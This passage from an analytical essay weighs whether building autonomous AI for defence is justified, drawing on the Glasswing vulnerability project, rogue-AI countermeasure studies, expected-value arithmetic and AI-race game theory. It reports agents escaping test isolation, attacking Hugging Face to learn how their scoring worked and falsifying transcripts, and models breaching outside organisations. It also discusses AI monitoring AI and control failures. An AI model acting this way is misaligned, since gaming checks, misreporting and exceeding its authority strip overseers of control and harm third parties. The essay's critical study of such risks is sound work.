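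Even a predictor can influence the world. If it forecasts a bank's collapse, people who believe it may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation brings it closer to that solution. With limited computing power it would only approximate the solution, so its estimates of harm could be wrong. The proposal is a research plan, and no one has yet tested whether safety improves this way in a system as capable as the ones the predictor is supposed to restrain.

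Bengio and colleagues concede limits beyond the risk that a malicious user turns a Scientist AI into an agent. They think it may be impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour, which makes it hard to specify for any guardrail exactly what counts as harm. They also expect that some people may deliberately release self-preserving AI, and those people would have no reason to install a guardrail. They accept that stopping a rogue superintelligence may take a safe superintelligent agent, so they do not claim that their alternative to defending with autonomous AI covers every case.

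### What the Mythos release showed

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a large practical test of how much a powerful model can help defenders when people decide what to do with its findings. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to use it for tasks like searching their own code for flaws and testing their defences.

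The model had a good deal of autonomy in how it searched. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws described in the company's technical post "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. But the model had no authority to change the software that the rest of the world uses. People checked the findings, told the maintainers and wrote or approved the fixes.

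That human work soon became the bottleneck. By the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In a separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

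In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The record of fixes had improved little by November, when VulnCheck counted 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed, or about 0.6 per cent (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

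This figure understates how useful the project was. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, so the count leaves out much of the partners' work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, although this number comes from Anthropic's survey and counts flaws found, not fixed. The public records are also inconsistent. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixes while its dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the discrepancy.

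Someone who accepts premise 3 could say that the backlog proves the point, because people were slower than the AI, and that the obvious remedy is to let the AI install its own fixes. This argument has some merit, since attackers can exploit an unpatched flaw before a volunteer has time to fix it.

But much of the delay had causes other than human reaction time. Companies using another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that they were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. More paid maintainers and better automated testing would therefore help, and neither requires giving an agent the authority to rewrite other people's software.

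The human checks also caught mistakes. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. An agent free to act on its own ratings would have made many unnecessary changes to important software, and each change could introduce a new flaw.

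The project also shows why preparation can make up for a slow response. If a company fixes a vulnerability in May, nobody has to react within seconds when an agent tries to exploit it in July. This advantage lasts only while defenders have the capability and attackers don't, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon. Defenders may therefore need a highly capable model early, which supports part of the case for staying near the frontier but doesn't show that they need a model with open-ended goals.

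### Hunting an AI that has already spread

Patching and guardrails are meant to stop a rogue AI before it gets far. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do if these defences failed and an AI spread around the world, threatening humanity or the survival of the US government. He looked only at measures with global reach that the US could take alone and at short notice, which excludes cutting power to particular data centres.

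The options that don't use AI would do great harm and might not work. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics, but it might take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Buildings would shield many of the computers, other nuclear powers might think they were under attack, and people would lose electricity they needed to fight back. Shutting down the internet would also do enormous damage. The United States might be able to turn off the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, but a clever AI could store the addresses and keep using the internet.

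Vermeer judges specialised AI "relatively more likely to be effective", while calling it highly speculative. He describes two designs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers everywhere and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. He calls both tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no agency, but software that breaks into computers, copies itself and changes its own code is hardly a tool in the ordinary sense. He treats an off switch for the vermin as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

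The hunter would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent and also stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements could be incompatible, since a hunter without the rogue AI's independence might lose to it. Dai saw the same tension in strategy-stealing. But the hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. This advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

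The study therefore gives premise 3 limited support. If a rogue AI has spread everywhere, AI may be the least bad way to fight it, but Vermeer concluded that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He also concluded that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand.

A hunter would also need a correctly identified target. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. A hunter that acted before then could attack another country's ordinary computers, which that country might reasonably see as an American attack.

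### Which threats need an autonomous defender?

A missile attack calls for a fast, automated defence. So does malicious software that behaves in a known way.

The case for autonomous defence is stronger when an adaptive AI agent has broken into a company's network. The company could reasonably let its own agent disconnect machines and reset passwords during the attack, because waiting for approval might mean losing the network. That defensive agent would count as autonomous, so premise 3 is partly right here. But it needs only a limited goal, authority over one network and an owner who can switch it off, and it doesn't need to be superintelligent.

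A rival state's superintelligence might invent weapons or plans that no human analyst would foresee. Countering them could require an equally intelligent system, but that system might only need to advise people and design defences. Some protections, such as requiring someone to physically turn a key to restart a power station, don't depend on the defender being cleverer than the attacker. As an alternative to trying to win the AI race, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's military AI.

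A defender with open-ended goals and broad authority is most plausibly needed against a rogue superintelligence that has already spread, keeps adapting and outthinks the people trying to contain it. Even then, an AI built to hunt it could have the limited goal of removing that one system. A permanent guardian against every future rogue AI would need a much broader mandate, and such a guardian is roughly what Bengio and colleagues mean when they say that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary. Nobody has shown that it would win, or that its builders could control it. Premise 3 assumes that AI of the same kind can counter the threat, but there may be no reliable defence once a rogue superintelligence is loose.

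## Could a defensive AI endanger its builder more than the threat does?

Premise 4 is that building autonomous AI is less dangerous to the builder than going without it. A government could be right that a rival will have superintelligence and that only another superintelligence could stop it, and still make its own country less safe by building one.

### An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower

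In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that an AI system that could defeat China's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, could probably defeat America's too. If its American builders lost control of it, the system they had built to use against China would threaten them instead. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. But the more someone relies on a decisive advantage to justify building such a system, the more damage they have to accept that losing control of it could do.

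The same assumption may also make an accident more likely. To be decisive, a system would have to outmatch every other advanced AI by then, as well as today's armies. A lead that large is most plausible if AI improves very suddenly, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research. Control methods that worked on one month's system might then fail on the next month's, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. In a race, states would be tempted to move those researchers from controlling AI to making it more capable.

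One objection is that nuclear arsenals could also destroy the countries that own them, yet the United States has survived owning one for eighty years. Katzke and Futerman reply that a bomb needs a person to use it, while much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act by itself. They expect a system built for a decisive advantage to be an agent with goals. This is plausible if the advantage depends on speed, but a superintelligence that only answered questions might still design weapons for people to build, and it would not control anything directly.

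A builder also has some protection from its own system that an enemy lacks. It owns the data centres, it can inspect the model, and it decides what the model can connect to. The argument therefore holds only if these protections would fail against a system that strong. Such a failure is hard to rule out for a system that can break into a nuclear power's best-defended networks from outside.

### War abroad and power at home

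A system that did exactly what its builders wanted could still put them in danger. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not provoke all-out nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the risk that a rival attacks the project. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. It might not know how close the project is to superintelligence, but a project that used so much energy and so many researchers would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Weak security would let spies steal the work and erase the lead, while strong security would give the rival more reason to attack.

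History gives some support to both sides. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not bomb the Soviet weapons project, so a state does not always attack a rival that is close to building a terrible weapon. But building the bomb first did not keep America safe. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the same argument, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and even.

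The third danger is that whoever controls a system that can defeat any foreign army, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, could also use it at home against Congress and the courts. With a perfectly obedient AI, they would not need soldiers and officials to go along with a coup. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders. But an AI that can refuse its operators is also harder to correct if its principles turn out to be wrong. A secret crash programme would leave little time to work out how to balance these risks, and would give the public no say.

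### How much risk is worth taking?

Premise 4 compares two risks, and simple arithmetic shows what the comparison depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a builder loses control of its own system, and *L* the loss if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that the threat comes, and *D* the loss if nobody answers it. Finally, let *r* be the share of *D* that the autonomous defence removes beyond what the best safer defence would remove. Building pays only if

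*q · D · r > p · L*

The left side is the average harm that building prevents, and the right side is the average harm that it adds.

Suppose the threat has a 30 per cent chance of occurring (*q* = 0.3) and would be half as bad as losing control of one's own system (*D* = 0.5*L*). Suppose also that the autonomous defence would remove an additional 40 per cent of the threat's harm, beyond what safer measures could (*r* = 0.4). The left side is then 0.3 × 0.5*L* × 0.4, or 0.06*L*, so building the defence is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 6 per cent.

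These numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the answer a great deal.

| Case | q | D | r | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.5*L* | 0.4 | 6% |
| The threat is almost certain | 0.9 | 0.5*L* | 0.4 | 18% |
| The threat is as bad as losing control | 0.3 | *L* | 0.4 | 12% |
| Safer defences work well | 0.3 | 0.5*L* | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| The threat is serious but recoverable | 0.3 | 0.01*L* | 0.4 | 0.12% |
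| Every number favours building | 0.9 | *L* | 0.9 | 81% |

The value of *r* depends on premise 3. If patched software, backups and supervised AI can prevent most of the harm, an autonomous defender adds little and even a small *p* is too high. The size of *D* relative to *L* is partly a value judgement. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Someone who agrees with Compton would set *D* much lower than *L*, while someone who thinks permanent subjection is as bad as extinction would set them equal.

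In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. They conclude that a state concerned only with its own survival would build. In the terms used here, *q* = 0.2, *D* = *L* and *r* = 1, where *r* = 1 means that American superintelligence would remove the Chinese danger completely. If it removed less than half of that danger, a 10 per cent risk would be too high even for a purely self-interested state.

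The comparison also leaves out the dangers of war and a coup, which belong on the right side. If the expected loss from these were 0.02*L*, the highest acceptable *p* in the starting example would fall from 6 to 4 per cent. *p* also has to cover the whole programme, because a builder that accepts a 2 per cent risk with each new generation of its system runs a total risk of nearly 10 per cent over five generations.

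A limited defender is much easier to justify. Suppose a company lets an agent disconnect machines during a break-in. If the agent malfunctions, the company loses a day's work worth $1 million, while a successful intruder would cost it $20 million. If the chance of an intruder is 20 per cent and the agent removes half the harm, it prevents $2 million in intrusion losses on average, so it would be worth having even if it were certain to malfunction once. A defender powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state has a far larger *L*, and premise 4 then holds only if *p* is very small.

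Hegseth's January memorandum in effect claims, without an estimate, that the left side is larger.

### What builders' own agents did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of a builder failing to control its own system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

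Flaws in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks but still took part. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Builders depend on such transcripts to find out what their agents have done.

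The direct damage was modest. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said that none of its customers' data was affected. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, so its own monitoring did not help stop it.

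OpenAI's record is the worst on this evidence, though other builders have had similar failures. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, based on reporting by The New York Times, lists about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions, including attempts to break into US government websites. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

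In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* adds that the company paused training of its most advanced models while it reviewed what had happened.

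The shelving is evidence in the builders' favour. OpenAI found a problem in testing, before the public had the model, and gave up the launch because of it. But by 19 November, less than two months after the news of the shelving, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI #195*. The date alone does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or become willing to accept more risk.

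### Why the incidents do not give a value for p

Nobody can calculate *p* from these cases. Most of them happened in tests, and OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals for the July test. The July attack was also not a full loss of control, because OpenAI owned the servers its agents ran on and could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

There is also no reliable rate for these incidents, because the public learns only about those that companies detect and disclose. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require independent researchers to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. No outsider currently has that much access to every company.

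Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" in this case. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she says that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour. The models were pursuing a high score on their task. She rightly corrects the idea that they had turned against their makers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly explains that the models used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. But a more capable system with a faulty reward function could still do serious harm without any hostility.

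A catastrophe of the kind *L* describes would require agents to pursue something their builder did not want, the builder to miss it, and the agents to be capable enough to do lasting harm or resist being stopped. The first two happened in July. Amodei thinks a swarm with the same level of misalignment and greater capability could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess by someone who sells AI models, but he has little commercial reason to exaggerate how badly they might behave.

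Builders may also find it harder to detect the next failure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers do not expect better security controls to be enough. The METR investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. His co-author Cotra thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier, a figure that describes her impression of its severity rather than a probability.

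Experts' estimates of the danger from AI do not give a value for *p* either. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) mentions a safety lead at Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. That is higher than the 6 per cent limit in the starting example, but it covers AI from every builder, so any one company's share would be smaller.

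### Would a careful builder do better?

A common reply is that a careful builder's *p* is lower than a rival's, so the careful builder should go first. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei has attributed some of Anthropic's incidents to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, and says the company still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae. These admissions make a very small *p* harder to believe at present.

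Even if the careful builder is safer than its rival, the reply works only if going first prevents the rival's system or makes it much safer. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of losing control and the careful builder has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful builder's success stops the rival from building, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If both build anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 28 per cent. Preventing the rival's system would probably take a decisive advantage, which would carry the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. Making it safer would require the rival to adopt the careful builder's methods, which it might do without a race.

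Another reply is that rogue AI from elsewhere will harm everyone anyway, so a country gains no safety by holding back. Open models are one possible source of such AI, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the closed models that attacked Hugging Face. On that estimate, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by about January 2027.

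This is a reason to think that *q* is high and to prepare defences, but it does not make the builder's own system any safer. Harm that will happen whether or not the builder goes ahead is no reason to build. Harm that the new defence would prevent is already counted in *q · D · r*. The reply therefore depends on how much a more autonomous defender would add to the safer measures, and a high *q* is not evidence of that. The rogue agents in July came from one of the leading American builders, though whether building raises *q* is a separate question.

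The third reply, that alignment research needs frontier models, has more evidence. In September Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. The July incident supports his claim, because nobody could have learned from the chatbots of 2023 how hundreds of capable agents would cooperate, and the investigators needed a frontier model to read the transcripts.

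But this is an argument for studying existing models. Amodei uses it to argue for slower progress, because he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Suppose two years of research on today's models would cut *p* from 10 to 4 per cent. In the starting example, building now would fail the test and building later would pass it, as long as the threat did not arrive in the meantime. Someone who wants to build the next model immediately has to explain what researchers could learn from it that they cannot learn from current models, and why that knowledge is worth the added risk.

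### What haste does to p

Haste contributed to the July breach. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to DT Next. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI then saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and needs to move faster on security.

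A release schedule was enough to cause this haste, and executives who believed national survival was at stake might feel much more pressure. Suppose *p* is 4 per cent for a builder that takes its time and 8 per cent for one that hurries. In the starting example, only the slower project is worth the risk. Hurrying might still be justified if an earlier defence were much better, but *r* would have to rise from 0.4 to more than 0.53.

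A builder can choose to go slower, though doing so has disadvantages. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The count doesn't indicate how serious the problems were, but a company in more of a hurry might have left many of them unfixed.

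Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date. It also quotes the company's warning to investors, in its share prospectus, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". If that is right, a builder can lower *p* only by giving up some of its lead, which it should protect according to the defensive-necessity argument. Anyone who uses the argument to call for speed must therefore show that moving faster will not leave less time for testing and control.

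## What do game-theoretic models of the race show?

Premise 5 is that building autonomous AI does not itself create or worsen the threat. Whether this is true depends partly on how a rival responds. If China would race whatever the United States did, American restraint would not reduce the threat. But if China would race only because it expected the United States to, American building contributes to the threat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these two cases.

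### Two small games

Suppose two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A state scores higher by racing whether its rival pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state certain that its rival would pause would still gain by racing.

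If a state that wins the race may lose control of what it has built, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

In this trust dilemma, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but pausing is now the better reply to a rival that pauses. Let *t* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing gives 3*t* on average, and racing gives 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Pausing is better when 3*t* is greater than 1 + *t*, that is, when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause.

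A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. The first game has one, mutual racing. The second has two, mutual racing and mutual pausing, and both sides prefer mutual pausing. Premise 5 holds in the first game, where the rival races regardless, but can fail in the second, where the rival's choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed revised payoffs of 3 for both racing alone and a mutual pause. These payoffs lie exactly on the border between the two games.

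### How much safety would a team give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be instead of only whether to race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

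A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains little.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 to its expected utility. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.05. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team cuts. With five teams the gain is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk subtracts only 0.02. The teams therefore cut safety until *s* is 0.4 and the chance of disaster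 is 60 per cent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because teams that hate losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than a team that knows nothing about its own strength. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the follower and enmity, *e*, is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20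 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. To win, the leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could only draw level by taking no precautions at all. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

In this model, reliable intelligence that a rival is only just behind is dangerous to have, yet people cite such intelligence as a reason to hurry. However, if enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. The model also gives teams no option to stop, so even a perfectly safe team keeps building.

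### Where the trust dilemma comes from

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from the assumption that states put their own survival first. Such a state fears being at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence. It also has reason to fear its own project, which could provoke a war, escape control or make a coup easier. If the rival is not building, the state faces only the dangers of its own project, so it prefers not to build. If the rival is building, the state would rather race than be left defenceless. This gives the same order of payoffs as the second table above.

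In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to have the 2 and the 0 swapped, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) If the rival pauses with probability *t*, the expected payoff is 10*t* for pausing and 1 + *t* for racing, so pausing is better once *t* exceeds about 11 per cent. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will pause. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough.

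According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma once loss of control is likely enough, and the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, racing alone becomes worse than a mutual pause once the chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 10 per cent when *k* is 9 and 1 per cent when *k* is 99.

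The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is ["well north of 50%"]. The post quotes him as reasoning that a country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working, aligned superintelligence. The 50 per cent figure follows only if doom is no worse than victory is good. The post also points out that how bad losing would be does not affect the crossover point, because nobody loses if both sides pause.

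Ash's fear of defeat still matters, because a greater fear makes a mutual pause harder to reach, even though it does not turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, victory is worth 1, a mutual pause 0 and catastrophe −9. If defeat is worth −1, pausing is the better choice when the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If defeat is worth −5, the rival must be more than 71 per cent likely to pause.

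A more basic objection is that leaders make a state's choices, and their interests may differ from those of their citizens. Suppose the second table gives the payoffs for a country's citizens, but its president would value racing alone at 4 because a victory would keep him in power. The president is then in a prisoner's dilemma, although the country is in a trust dilemma. One commenter on the post added that superintelligence might let a leader who would otherwise die of old age live more or less forever. The post's author replied that few people in government think this way, though heads of AI companies might.

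Leaders would also die in a catastrophe, so their interests overlap at least partly with everyone else's. But Katzke and Futerman get their result by assuming that decision-makers put the state's survival first, and a leader who expects large private gains from winning might not. American labs could also keep racing one another even if both governments preferred a pause.

### The four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing, and four variables describe the situation:

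- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. At 0 the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability determines who wins.

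Racing gives a state a better chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call 15 per cent an evidence-based estimate, but these figures do not establish any particular number. They also do not compare a race with a pause, and the model depends on that comparison.

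Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the second table above.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Two thresholds for each state decide which world applies. Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ be the boost from racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

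*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *R* − 1

and prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *R* − 1

If two states are level (Δ = 0, so *R* = 0.5) in a winner-take-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1, then *B* is 1.5. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. The states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.59, in Trust if it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.86.

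In this case defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. Someone who thinks subjection to a rival is as bad as extinction would set *C* at 0 and should want to race. Someone who thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is three times the gap between victory and defeat would set it at 3. The payoffs to one state are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
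|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1: pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| *C* = 1: race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3: pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| *C* = 3: race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

At *C* = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3 it is a trust dilemma, in which pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than about 48 per cent likely to pause.

A gap between the two states changes the result. If *C* stays at 3 but Δ is 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, which is worth the risk because it would otherwise very probably lose. The frontrunner would still rather pause and keep a 62 per cent chance of a safe win than race and endanger itself. This is Subversion, and it occurs for every *C* between 1.35 and 3.56 if the other values stay the same. Reassuring the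 laggard would not be enough, because it races even when it is certain that the frontrunner will pause. It would need a better deal, such as a guaranteed share of the winner's gains.

The thresholds also move when the assumptions change. These are for two states that are level:

| Assumptions | Pausing beats racing if the rival pauses | Pausing beats racing even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
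| As above | *C* over 1.59 | *C* over 8.86 |
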